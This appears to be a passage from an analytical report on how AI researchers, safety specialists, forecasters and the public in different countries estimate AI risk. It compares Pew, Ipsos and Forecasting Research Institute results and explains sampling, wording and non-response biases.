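A bigger problem is that the people who replied may differ from those who didn't. Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted the conferences, and the attendees knew them, which helps explain why 65% of the general intelligence group answered and only 10% of the Greek association did. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and long-standing critic of AI research who had spoken at the philosophy conference, refused to take part and called the questionnaire "biased". Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 non-respondents to answer, to check whether critics like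 him were missing from the results, but only three did, which is too few to tell.

Computer scientists already disagreed about AI risk by the early 1970s. Müller and Bostrom cite a poll of 67 British and American computer scientists that the AI researcher Donald Michie published in 1973. Of those who answered a question about the risk of intelligent machines eventually taking over human affairs, about half called it negligible and most of the others called it substantial.

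### Employer or speciality?

Risk estimates differ more by speciality than by employer. Among AI authors, academics and industry researchers had the same median. In the 2021 MIRI survey of safety specialists, respondents at OpenAI had a median of 26%, the same as everyone who named an employer other than MIRI, a group that included people at university centres. Only a few respondents worked at OpenAI, so this is weak evidence, but it agrees with the much larger survey of AI authors. The median seems to differ little or not at all between universities and companies, but it is at least twice as high among AI safety specialists as among AI researchers in general.

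Estimates can differ between organisations of the same type. MIRI's staff gave far higher estimates than other safety specialists, and a survey that recorded only the type of employer, such as "non-profit" or "safety organisation", would miss this difference.

None of these surveys can show whether working on safety makes people more worried or worried people choose to work on safety. Grace and colleagues found that AI authors who had thought a lot about the subject gave a median of 9%, higher than other authors' median but well below the summit's 25%. Thinking about the subject may have raised their estimates, but they may also have thought about it because they were already worried. Separating the two explanations would require asking the same people more than once, for example when they begin a doctorate in machine learning and again five years later, when some have moved into safety research.

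## Public opinion across countries

Surveys of AI researchers are too small to give figures for most individual countries. Polls of the general public are large enough, but they usually measure feelings such as concern or nervousness rather than probability estimates. On most general questions, people in Australia, Canada and the United States are among the most uneasy about AI. The evidence for the common belief that people in Asia worry least is much weaker.

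### The main polls

In 2025, Pew Research Center surveyed 28,333 adults in 24 countries and another 5,023 in the United States. Respondents could say they were more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally concerned and excited about "the increased use of artificial intelligence in daily life". *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports that the United States and Italy had the largest share of adults who were more concerned than excited (50% each), and South Korea had the smallest (16%). The median across the 25 countries was 34%.

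Pew extended the survey to 37 countries in 2026, and *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) presents the results. The share of people mainly concerned about AI was highest in Australia (53%), the United States and Brazil (both 52%), and Canada (50%), according to a summary by the Russian news agency АПН, *Люди по всему миру рассказали, чего они ожидают от ИИ* (2026). In Ghana, Nigeria, Israel, South Korea and Bangladesh, more people were mainly excited than mainly concerned.

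The polling company Ipsos (2026) surveyed 23,532 adults under 75 in 32 countries between 20 March and 3 April 2026. On average, 50% agreed with the statement "Products and services using artificial intelligence make me nervous", with agreement ranging from 30% in Israel to 67% in Canada and Australia. Agreement with a separate statement that replaced "nervous" with "excited" ranged from 26% in Canada to 83% in China.

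The overall picture can depend on which question a poll asks. In September 2026, Gallup also published results from 37 countries, and in 34 of them more adults had positive than negative feelings about AI (Chalfant, 2026, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*). In the same month, Pew reported more concern than excitement in most of the 37 countries it surveyed.

### English-speaking countries and Asia

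The table gives average results for four groups of countries, counting each country equally. The "mainly concerned" column uses Pew's 2025 data and the other two use the Ipsos data, which cover more countries in most groups.

| Group | Mainly concerned | Nervous | Excited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wealthy English-speaking countries | 46% | 65% | 35% |
| Continental Europe | 37% | 47% | 40% |
| Latin America | 41% | 47% | 56% |
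| Asia | 24% | 49% | 71% |

(The first group is Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States, plus Ireland and New Zealand in the Ipsos columns. Asia excludes Israel and Turkey.)

People in English-speaking countries tend to worry most about AI. Of the 32 countries in the Ipsos poll, Canada, Australia, New Zealand and the United States had the most nervous respondents. YouGov's *English-speaking Western countries more negative about AI than Western Europeans* found that 31–36% of people in Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States expected AI's drawbacks to outweigh its benefits, compared with 14–27% in the Western European countries surveyed.

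But there are clear exceptions. In Pew's 2025 survey, a larger share of people were mainly concerned in Italy (50%), Brazil (48%) and Greece (47%) than in Canada (45%), and Britain was level with Spain and Argentina at 39%. Language is also a poor explanation, since English is an official language in Nigeria, Kenya and South Africa, where only 24–31% were mainly concerned.

The claim about Asia depends on the survey question. Asian countries had by far the lowest average in Pew's survey, but in the Ipsos poll they were slightly more nervous than continental Europe. India (63%), Thailand (61%) and Singapore (58%) were among the ten most nervous countries. Most of the Asian countries stood out in that poll for their excitement.

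India's responses show how the two results can be consistent. India had one of the lowest shares of mainly concerned people in Pew's survey (19%) and one of the highest shares of nervous people in the Ipsos poll. In the Ipsos poll, 63% of Indians were nervous and 79% were excited, so at least 42% were both (63 + 79 − 100). In Pew's survey, people with both feelings could choose "equally concerned and excited", which would not count as mainly concerned. Another 26% of Indians gave Pew no answer, and excluding them raises the mainly concerned share to about 26%.

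Asia-educated AI researchers showed a similar mix of hope and fear in the 2023 survey of AI authors. Researchers and the public are very different groups, so this may be a coincidence. Still, in both groups, the results for Asia differ depending on whether people can express hope and fear separately or must weigh one against the other.

Across the 22 countries in both polls, the correlation between the share of people who are mainly concerned about AI and the share who are nervous about it is only 0.40, or 0.56 without India. The year between the polls is unlikely to explain much of the mismatch, because attitudes have been fairly stable recently. In the United States, the share mainly concerned rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023 and was 52% again in June 2026, according to Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026).

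### From general concern to catastrophe

The ranking of countries also changes with the harm in question. South Koreans were the least concerned about AI in general in Pew's 2025 survey. Yet АПН reports that in the 2026 survey they tied with Australians as most likely to expect AI to destroy more jobs than it creates (76%). They were also the most likely to expect it to widen the gap between rich and poor (54%).

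In *Public Comfort and Concern with Artificial Intelligence*, Bautista, Sparkman and Schapiro (2026) analysed International Social Survey Programme responses from about 42,000 adults in 29 countries, collected between late 2022 and early 2026. In the average country, about 60% were worried that machines, computer programs and AI would take over many human jobs in the next 10 years. The share was 82% in the Philippines, 68% in the United States and 43% in Finland.

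The other two questions were about riding in a driverless car and having an operation performed by a robot. Americans were more uneasy than average about the car but close to average on the operation. Responses varied widely within Asia. People in Japan and South Korea were relatively comfortable with both, while people in the Philippines were the most uneasy on all three questions.

If country rankings change between questions about jobs and surgery, they could also change between questions about general concern and human extinction. A 2026 poll described by GZERO Media (2026) covered concerns closer to catastrophic harm. Loss of human control over advanced AI was among the most common concerns, and many respondents described scenarios in which AI "takes control". Respondents in the United States and Canada had the most negative views on whether AI would make society better or worse.

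That ranking is based on opinions about AI's overall effect on society, not about loss of control, so we can't tell from it whether Americans and Canadians are also the most likely to expect a catastrophe. Someone may think AI will make society worse because it will take office jobs, without ever having considered extinction.

### Income, use and trust

Worry is more common in richer countries, as Pew found in its 2026 survey. Gallup calls a similar finding the "Paradox of the Worried West". Gault (2026) reports in *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* that wealthy countries with many daily AI users tended to be more fearful about the future.

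Evidence about individuals suggests that people who have more money or use AI more tend to be less worried about it. Ipsos found that people with higher incomes were the least nervous. *Concern and excitement about AI* (Poushter et al., 2025) reports that people with less education were more likely to be mainly concerned in about half of the countries, and that people who spent less time online were more concerned in many of them. In Greece, 20% of those online almost constantly were mainly concerned, compared with 52% of those online less often.

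These results are compatible because a difference between countries need not hold between the people within them. Suppose 80% of people in a rich country use AI regularly, and 40% of these users are worried, compared with 60% of non-users. In a poorer country, only 20% use AI, and 15% of users and 35% of non-users are worried. Users are less worried than non-users in both places, but national worry is higher in the country with more users:

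Rich country: 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 60% = 44%

Poorer country: 0.2 × 15% + 0.8 × 35% = 31%

Something else about rich countries must make people there more worried, whether or not they use AI. It may be the kind of work they do, since GZERO Media notes that fear of losing white-collar and entry-level jobs is especially acute in advanced economies. But Japan and Israel are also wealthy, and respondents there were the least nervous in the Ipsos poll.

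Trust in one's own country to regulate AI seems to go with a more favorable view of AI, both across countries and among individuals. Across the 25 countries in Pew's 2025 survey, the correlation between concern about AI and trust in one's own country to regulate it effectively is −0.51. In Greece, for example, 22% trusted their country to do so and 47% were mainly concerned, while in India the figures were 89% and 19%. Poushter and colleagues also found that individuals who were more enthusiastic about AI were generally more likely to trust their country to regulate it.

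A correlation of −0.51 means that trust accounts for only about a quarter of the variation between countries. Exceptions include Australia and Canada, where people were worried despite fairly high trust (65% and 64%), and Japan, where people were relatively calm although trust was only 41%. The direction of cause is also unclear. Trust in regulators may reassure people, or people who like AI may see fewer ways for regulators to fail.

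People may also feel better about AI if they expect to gain from it. In China, 85% thought that products using AI had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 34% in Canada. Ipsos suggests that the main divide is between countries that want to protect the status quo and those that want to change it and see technology as a shortcut to a better economy. Countries that were excited about AI tended to expect economic gains from it. But economic optimism and excitement about AI could both reflect a hopeful national mood, so the pattern is only weak evidence that expected gains improve people's views of AI. South Korea also shows that people can expect heavy job losses without being mainly concerned about AI.

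Age is unlikely to explain much of the difference between countries. In 18 of Pew's 25 countries, adults aged 50 and over were more likely than those under 35 to be mainly concerned about AI. The gap was large in Greece, where 59% of older adults and 18% of younger ones were mainly concerned. But if a tenth of Greece's population were in the older group instead of the younger one, the share of the country mainly concerned would be only about four percentage points higher. In the Ipsos poll, under-35s were the most likely to be nervous as well as the most likely to be excited, so young people are not consistently calmer.

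Bautista and colleagues estimate that differences between countries account for only 5–7% of the variation in attitudes to AI, so most disagreement is between people in the same country. That share would still be consistent with a typical country being about 10 percentage points above or below the average. A country's poll results can therefore differ visibly from the average even if nationality is a poor guide to what any one person thinks.

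### Comparing answers across countries

Some differences between countries come from how pollsters find respondents. In Pew's 2025 survey, 43% of Indonesian adults had heard nothing about AI, while 86% of Indonesians in that year's Ipsos poll said they had a good understanding of it. These figures are very unlikely to describe the same population.

The most likely explanation is that the polls reached different groups of Indonesians. Pew interviewed a national sample face to face, while Ipsos's international polls rely mainly on online panels. In countries where many people have little internet access, these panels reach mostly urban, educated and better-off people. If these people are more excited about AI than the rest of the population, the Ipsos poll will overstate national excitement in Indonesia but not in Sweden, where almost everyone is online.

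The survey method can also affect answers. Pew interviewed people by telephone in most of the wealthy countries and face to face in most of the others, but it surveyed Australians and Americans mostly online. Both countries were near the top for concern. People may give milder answers to an interviewer than they do online, which would exaggerate the gap between these two countries and the rest. But Italians were just as concerned, and they were surveyed by telephone, so the method can't be the whole explanation.

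National differences in how readily people agree with statements are a particular problem for agree/disagree polls. Indians were well above average in agreeing that AI makes them nervous, that it makes them excited, that it won't discriminate, and that people won't discriminate. In Japan, agreement was low on nearly every statement, including that companies should disclose their use of AI (68%, the lowest of the 32 countries). Japan's low nervousness and India's high nervousness may partly reflect how readily people in each country agree with statements in general.

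Subtracting each country's excited share from its nervous share largely cancels out a general tendency to agree. The result is +41 points for Canada, +31 for the United States, −16 for both India and Japan, and −43 for China. The correlation with Pew's measure of concern then rises from 0.40 to 0.61. Part of this increase must arise because Pew's question also weighs concern against excitement, so the increase doesn't measure how much the tendency to agree matters. On this measure, the wealthy English-speaking countries are still the most negative, and every Asian country leans towards excitement.

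Some populations also prefer strong answers such as "very worried", while others avoid them. Bautista and colleagues reduced this problem by combining "very" and "somewhat" worried into one category. Translation is harder to correct for. "Nervous" might be translated as a word closer to "afraid" in one language and "tense" in another, and people would agree more readily with the milder word. A ranking is less likely to result from translation if it appears in several polls with different wording. This is another reason to trust the high position of Australia and Canada more than India's position in any single poll.

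### Experts and the public in the same country

Comparing experts with the public in one country avoids most of these problems. Pew Research Center did this in 2024 by surveying 5,410 US adults and the AI experts whose trust in companies differed by employer. Among the public, 51% were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, compared with 15% of the experts. That 36-point gap is slightly wider than the one in Pew's 2025 survey between the United States, one of the two most worried of the 25 countries, and South Korea, the least worried.

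Experts were also much more likely than the public to expect AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years (56% versus 17%). Women are more wary of AI than men in both groups, so a shortage of women among the experts could widen the gap. But this can't explain the whole gap, because even female experts were more likely to expect a positive effect (36%) than men in the general public (22%). Experts may also differ from other adults in education, income and job security, and Pew did not weight the experts' answers to represent the whole profession.

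The gap between the public and experts depends on the harm. Among the public, 56% were highly concerned about job losses, compared with 25% of experts, but the two groups were about equally concerned about inaccurate information and biased decisions. Only 9% of the public and 11% of experts expected AI to have a positive effect on elections, as Rossi (2026) notes in *When experts and the public see AI differently*. Experts were more pessimistic than the public about truck drivers, though, with 62% expecting fewer jobs, compared with 33% of the public.

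In *Misalignments in AI Perception*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024) at RWTH Aachen University in Germany surveyed 1,110 members of the public and 119 academic AI experts about 71 short scenarios, ranging from AI that "creates many jobs" to AI that "considers humans as a threat". Each respondent rated 15 randomly chosen scenarios on separate six-point scales for how likely they were within 10 years, how risky for the respondent personally, how useful, and how positive or negative overall.

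Experts thought the scenarios more likely than the public did, but also less risky, more useful and more positive. In their overall judgements, the public gave risk half as much weight as benefit, while experts gave it a third as much weight as benefit.

Experts may thus be less alarmed partly because they give risks less weight, even when they expect AI to do more. But the likelihood ratings combine welcome and unwelcome scenarios, so they don't show that experts expect more harm. Each scenario also averaged only about 25 expert ratings, too few to compare experts and the public precisely on any one scenario.

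Greater worry among the public doesn't imply a higher risk estimate. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, the public's median probability of an AI disaster much less severe than extinction was lower than the experts'. Likewise, when Canadians are more worried than Koreans, they don't necessarily estimate a higher risk.

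## Forecasting tournaments and standing panels

The Forecasting Research Institute has twice collected AI risk estimates in a more demanding way than most polls, which take a few minutes and pay people the same whatever they answer. In a 2022 tournament and a monthly panel that started in 2025, it asked people to study precisely defined events, explain their reasoning and compete for accuracy prizes. Superforecasters and experts disagreed sharply about AI in the tournament. The two groups now agree much more about how fast AI will progress, but it isn't clear that they agree more about the risk of catastrophe.

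### How the 2022 tournament worked

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, according to an account Williams wrote with the institute. Of the experts, 32 specialised in AI, 12 in biological risk, 12 in nuclear risk and 9 in climate change, while 15 studied threats to humanity in general. The institute contacted research organisations and university departments, advertised on blogs and Twitter, and chose the applicants with the most relevant experience.

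The experts were therefore volunteers, not a representative sample of their professions. About 42% of them had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and it has long taken AI risk seriously.

Participants first made forecasts alone, then worked in teams of only superforecasters or only experts, and then in mixed teams. In the last stage, they saw another team's arguments and could revise their forecasts again.

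Forecasts about distant dates such as 2100 can't be checked in time to award prizes for accuracy, so the institute used reciprocal scoring for dates after 2030. Forecasters gave their own probabilities and also predicted what the other superforecasters and experts would say, and those who best predicted the others' answers earned more. The idea is that if everyone else is trying to be accurate, a careful estimate of the truth is also a good guess at their answers. Hadshar adds that there were also prizes for good written explanations, to encourage forecasters to persuade each other with sound arguments.

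In both groups, people with better reciprocal scores gave lower estimates of extinction risk. The top fifth of superforecasters gave a median estimate of 0.088% for extinction from AI by 2100, and the top fifth of AI experts (only five people) gave a median of 0.24%. This could mean that better forecasters are less worried, but a simpler explanation is that people often assume others think as they do. Most superforecasters gave low estimates, so someone who also thought the risk was low would have guessed their answers more easily.

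### Where the groups disagreed

The table shows median forecasts for AI. A catastrophe here means that AI causes the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years.

| Event | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
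| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

In the institute's full report, the median probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was 2% among specialists in other risks, such as nuclear war and pandemics, and 4.75% among people who study existential risk in general. Knowledge of AI doesn't explain the gap between experts and superforecasters very well. Nuclear and biological specialists presumably know less about AI than AI researchers do, yet their median was much closer to the AI experts' than to the superforecasters'. The experts all worked on large-scale risks or had volunteered for a tournament about them.

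The ratio between the two groups' extinction medians falls from 200 for 2030 to 37 for 2050 and 8 for 2100. The 2030 ratio shouldn't be taken too literally, because few people can tell a one-in-a-million chance from a one-in-100,000 chance, and an experiment run alongside the tournament found that wording can greatly change the public's answers for probabilities this small. But the pattern suggests that the groups disagree more about the next few decades than about the century as a whole.

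Dividing each group's extinction median by its catastrophe median gives a rough idea of how likely it thinks a catastrophe would be to end in extinction:

Superforecasters: 0.38% ÷ 2.13% ≈ 18%

AI experts: 3% ÷ 12% = 25%

These figures are fairly close, so most of the disagreement about extinction comes from an earlier step, namely whether AI will kill a tenth of humanity at all. (The calculation is rough because the middle answer to each question may come from a different person.)

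Superforecasters also gave low probabilities for other kinds of extinction. Their median for extinction through nuclear war by 2100 was 0.074%, while nuclear experts gave 0.55%, about seven times as much and almost the same ratio as for AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that people who gave higher estimates for AI also tended to do so for nuclear war and biological risks. Part of the AI gap therefore seems to reflect a more general difference in how the two groups judge threats to human survival.

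The institute also asked how to divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among different risks. Both groups gave AI the largest share, even though the superforecasters' estimates of AI risk were low.

A survey after the tournament told forecasters to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would exist by 2070. Its results aren't good evidence about how much AGI matters to either group, because the follow-up question, as Hadshar quotes it, didn't name AI as the cause of human extinction. Superforecasters who answered the survey had given a median of 0.225% for extinction from AI by 2100, and then gave 1% under this assumption. The AI experts' median rose from 2% to 6%. The tournament's medians for extinction from any cause were also 1% for superforecasters and 6% for experts, so the increases may come mostly from the broader question.

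### Why debate changed so little

The organisers had expected discussion to bring the groups' views closer together, according to *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*. It did not do so on the questions where they had disagreed most, including extinction from AI. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months, even though participants could earn money for persuasive arguments.

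Karger and colleagues think participants may have looked for evidence that confirmed their existing beliefs, especially on questions about the distant future, where they would never face embarrassing feedback. They point out that the people most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the long run but not the short run, and overestimated how worried others were about the long run.

The long-run forecasts are weak evidence of bias. Even without bias, someone who thinks AI will become dangerous only when it is far more capable than people should give ordinary forecasts for the next two years and alarming ones for 2100. Misjudging other forecasters' views is a clearer mistake, but someone can make it and still be right about AI.

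Participants commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement also described practical obstacles: hastily written notes, waits of more than a week for a reply, and teams of about a dozen mostly anonymous usernames. Another commenter gives dropout rates of 51% for the experts and 19% for the superforecasters. If the experts who left were less worried than those who stayed, the final expert medians would be too high, but the reverse is equally possible. More time might not have produced agreement. In a smaller follow-up project, sceptics spent a median of about 80 hours, and the two sides still ended far apart.

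### What the accuracy check can show

By mid-2025, the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* reports that superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were about equally accurate overall. The most and least accurate groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a gap that chance could easily explain. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public.

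Experts did better on AI. The table shows the probability each group had given to what actually happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| AI's score on MMLU (knowledge of many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| AI's score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

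Experts were more accurate than superforecasters on these four outcomes, but they still did badly. The Brier score, a standard measure of such forecasts, is the squared difference between the probability and the result (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Lower scores are better, and always forecasting 50% earns 0.25. The experts' probabilities would score an average of about 0.58 and the superforecasters' about 0.82.

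Superforecasters did better than experts on climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, while experts expected $3.50. It cost about $7.50. Both groups overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air, but superforecasters overestimated it by less.

In both fields, experts expected faster technological progress than superforecasters did, which made the experts more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology. The AI results may therefore show that experts are optimistic about progress in their own fields, and that this optimism happened to be justified in AI. All four AI results also depend on the same rapid improvement in language models, so they are weaker evidence than four independent successes would be.

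A forecaster who predicted every AI benchmark score correctly could still be wrong about whether people will be able to control more advanced systems. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the 38 questions and their estimates of long-term risk, so their accuracy gives no reason to prefer either high or low estimates.

Even waiting until 2100 might not settle the matter. If humanity survives, that outcome will have had a probability of 99.62% according to the superforecasters and 97% according to the AI experts. Suppose a historian had started with equal confidence in the two forecasts. Their confidence in the superforecasters' figure should then rise to:

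99.62 ÷ (99.62 + 97) ≈ 50.7%

Comparing the groups is more useful on questions where they differ more and the answer will come sooner. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, which superforecasters gave a 1% chance and experts 9%. The result could be strong evidence of which group understood the pace of AI progress in 2022, but much weaker evidence of which was right about extinction.

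### A panel that answers every month

To recruit experts for its standing panel, the institute started with lists of people policymakers would be likely to consult, such as highly cited computer scientists, economists who study AI, technical staff at AI companies and researchers at policy institutes. It also recruited 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. Experts receive $2,000 a year for completing every survey, superforecasters $1,000, and members of the public $8 per survey. There are also prizes for accuracy. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys, and the median superforecaster spent 90.

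Because Murphy and colleagues invited experts from lists, they could compare those who responded with those invited. They found that 28% of respondents had ties to effective altruism, compared with 14% of those invited. Staff at the leading AI companies made up 18% of those invited but only 8% of respondents. The researchers correct for this by giving more weight to the answers of underrepresented groups, and report that doing so makes little difference to their main results, which are about AI progress and adoption. The correction could matter more for questions about catastrophe if people with ties to effective altruism give higher estimates.

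The ninth survey, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, covered major risks and produced the medians given earlier for the probability of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050 (62% for experts, 70% for superforecasters and 35% for the public). The Forecasting Research Institute reports that both experts and superforecasters think such an event, if it happens, is as likely to come by 2035 as later. The causes they mentioned most often were cyberattacks and errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure.

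Like the tournament, the survey included a question about an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity. The table shows the experts' median probabilities if AI in 2030 is still only an assistant (slow progress) and if it at least matches the best humans (rapid progress).

| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

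If AI progress is rapid, the experts' median probability of a catastrophe of this size from any cause by 2100 is 15%. The institute also calculated AI's share of each expert's total estimate, and the median share was about two-thirds with rapid progress and 30% with slow progress. Many experts therefore see AI as the main threat only if it advances quickly.

The institute's published summary gives median probabilities of this catastrophe for experts but not for superforecasters.

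### Has the gap closed?

Experts and superforecasters now disagree less about how much AI will change society. In mid-2025 and again in spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked panellists the same question, which was to rate AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale from 5 to 10, where electricity is an 8 and the rise of humans is a 10. Among panellists who answered both times, the mean rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters. The gap between the groups fell by about half, from 0.36 to 0.17.

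On some questions, superforecasters now expect faster progress than experts do. The median superforecaster expected that by 2028 AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. The median expert said 2030 and the median member of the public 2037. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters had been more sceptical than experts about progress on AI benchmarks.

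The groups may still disagree about catastrophe. Superforecasters' higher estimate for an event that kills 50 people can't be compared with their lower estimate for extinction, because the events are so different. In the tournament, sceptical forecasters argued that killing everyone would be extremely hard to organise, that millions of people live in remote places and that humans would defend themselves. These arguments give little reason to doubt that a software failure could do $100 billion of damage. Superforecasters could therefore have given both estimates without changing their minds.

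The catastrophe question allows a better comparison because the tournament and the panel defined the event in almost the same way. In 2022, the tournament's AI experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 12%. In 2026, the panel's experts put it at 10% if AI progress is rapid and 2% if it is slow, so their overall estimate is probably well below 12%.

This doesn't mean that experts have become less worried. The tournament's AI experts were about 30 people who had volunteered to discuss threats to humanity, whereas the panel includes economists and company engineers whom the institute invited because of their work. The gap may have looked smaller if the tournament had included a broader group of experts. If superforecasters still gave 2.13%, the panel experts' estimate would match theirs in the slow scenario and be nearly five times as high in the rapid one. But without the superforecasters'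 2026 medians, we can't tell whether or how their estimate has changed.

To show whether the gap has closed, the institute would need to ask the panel the tournament's extinction question word for word. Reporting separately on people who took part in both projects would also help.

### Why the public is more worried but gives lower probabilities

The public's 35% for a major AI-driven harm event seems to conflict with the polls in which ordinary people are much more worried about AI than experts are. The conflict can't be due only to polls and panels reaching different people, because the public within the panel is also less optimistic about AI than the experts. In the Forecasting Research Institute's spring 2026 survey, 42% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 57.5% of experts and 69.8% of superforecasters. The public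 also expected slower progress than either group.

Someone who expects slower progress, with AI remaining a limited tool for decades, has good reason to give a lower probability to disasters such as AI bringing down a power grid by 2050. They can still dislike what AI does to their job or their children's schooling. In the spring survey, 36.9% of the public thought AI would make people better at difficult decisions, and 39% thought it would make them worse. These losses would make people worried about AI but would not count as major harm events.

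Experts and superforecasters expect AI to have larger effects, both good and bad. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that forecasters associated rapid progress with a ten-year rise in life expectancy. A person who expects benefits on that scale may assign a high probability to a serious accident and still think that AI will be good for the country overall.

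The panel's public members may also be less worried than Americans in general. They came mostly from an online research platform, and the institute chose people who had been especially engaged in its earlier studies. In Pew Research Center's 2024 survey, 17% of US adults expected a positive effect, compared with 42% of the panel's public members. The experts in the two surveys gave almost identical answers (56% and 57.5%), so wording alone probably doesn't explain the difference between the public samples. A more typical group of Americans might have given a probability other than 35%, although greater worry wouldn't necessarily have raised it.

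### Where the forecasters come from

Murphy and colleagues report that 67% of the panel's experts who answered the first survey lived in North America, compared with 60% of the people on the original invitation lists. Of the people on those lists, 23% lived in Europe, 14% in Asia and 3% in the rest of the world. The panel's public members are weighted to match the US population.

The lists favour the United States and Britain. Many of the policy experts work at organisations such as the Brookings Institution, RAND and GovAI, and some of the economists came from a panel of US experts. Even if everyone invited had taken part, the results wouldn't represent expert opinion worldwide, though the selection makes sense for a project about what advisers to Western policymakers think.

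Less is known about where superforecasters come from. Most earned the title by finishing in the top 2% of a forecasting tournament funded by a US intelligence research agency, and others did well on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting website. Both were in English, so the group probably leans towards English-speaking countries. The institute's summaries of the 2022 tournament give participants' expertise but not their nationality. Williams notes only that the separate public survey covered college graduates, largely from Britain and the United States.

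No forecasting platform appears to have published AI risk estimates by region. Metaculus, a large forecasting website, publishes a single combined forecast for each question, which doesn't show whether answers differ between regions. In 2023, Hadshar recorded its figures as 1.9% for extinction from AI by 2100 and 3.99% for an AI failure that kills more than a tenth of humanity.

The standing panel records which continent its experts live on, but uses this information only to weight their answers. Weighting hardly changes the results, but that is weak evidence about whether regions differ. In the first survey, it reduced the North American share from 67% to 62%, which would lower the overall average by only one percentage point even if North Americans' average estimate were 20 points higher than everyone else's.

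Publishing the catastrophe forecasts by continent would therefore be more informative, though the groups would be small. If 14% of the panel's 339 experts lived in Asia, that group would have about 47 people, and the margin of error for a share near one half would be about plus or minus 14 percentage points. A sample of that size would be enough to detect a very large difference from North America, but not a difference the size of those between regions in the 2023 survey of AI authors.

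## How samples and question wording create or hide differences

Two groups with the same beliefs can give different risk estimates, because the people who reply may be unusual members of their group or the groups may have answered differently worded questions. The 2023 survey of AI authors is the main source of estimates by region and employer. Uneven response rates between sectors and regions probably moved its overall mean by no more than about a percentage point. Changing a few words in the extinction question doubled the median, an effect as large as the difference between researchers educated in Asia and those educated in North America.

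### Who replies to a survey

Suppose each person on an invitation list has some probability of replying, p, and would give the answer y. The average answer among the people who reply then differs from the average for the whole list by:

Non-response bias = Cov(p, y) ÷ mean of p

Cov, short for covariance, is positive if people with higher answers are more likely to reply, negative if they are less likely to, and zero if replying is unrelated to the answer. A low response rate therefore magnifies the bias from any link between answers and replying, but doesn't cause bias by itself.

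Suppose half the people invited to a survey are worried about AI, and their response rate is two percentage points higher than everyone else's. If the two rates are 16% and 14%, worried people will send about 53% of the replies. If the rates are 5% and 3%, they will send about 63%.

The response rate for the survey of AI authors was 17% in 2022 and 15% in 2023. AI Impacts, which runs that survey, puts the rate for O'Donovan and colleagues' survey of AI researchers at 4%. AI Impacts isn't a neutral judge of a competing survey, but a rate that low would leave much more room for bias.

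Grace and colleagues took several steps to attract people with no special interest in AI risk. In the invitation, they described the topic only as the future of AI progress. In a pilot, they offered $50 to one group and nothing to another. The paid group was much more likely to reply, so they extended the offer to everyone.

Some groups were less likely to reply to the survey, according to public information on 369 people who replied and 589 who did not. Industry workers were 61% as common among those who replied as among those who didn't. People in Asia were 84% as likely to reply as the average person invited, and authors with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely.

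How much could the shortage of industry researchers matter? Suppose they made up 30% of the people invited, and their mean risk estimate was 10 percentage points higher than everyone else's. (Both figures are assumptions.) With an overall response rate of 15%, about 9.7% of industry researchers and 17.3% of the others must have replied. With only two groups, the covariance is the product of their shares of the list, the difference in their response rates and the difference in their mean answers:

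Cov(p, y) = 0.30 × 0.70 × (0.097 − 0.173) × 10 ≈ −0.16

Bias = −0.16 ÷ 0.15 ≈ −1.1 percentage points

A 10-point gap between the two groups would make the survey's mean about 1.1 points too low, which is small next to a mean of 16.2%. The real error is probably smaller, because a gap that large would be surprising for two groups with the same median.

The shortage of replies from Asia matters even less. Asia-educated researchers supplied about 39% of the answers in the regional breakdown, so they may have been about 46% of the people invited (39 ÷ 0.84). If the share who put the risk of extinction at 10% or more were five points higher among them than among other researchers, giving them their full weight would raise the overall share by only about 0.4 points. AI Impacts notes that this bias makes AI look less risky, whereas critics suspect the survey of exaggerating the danger.

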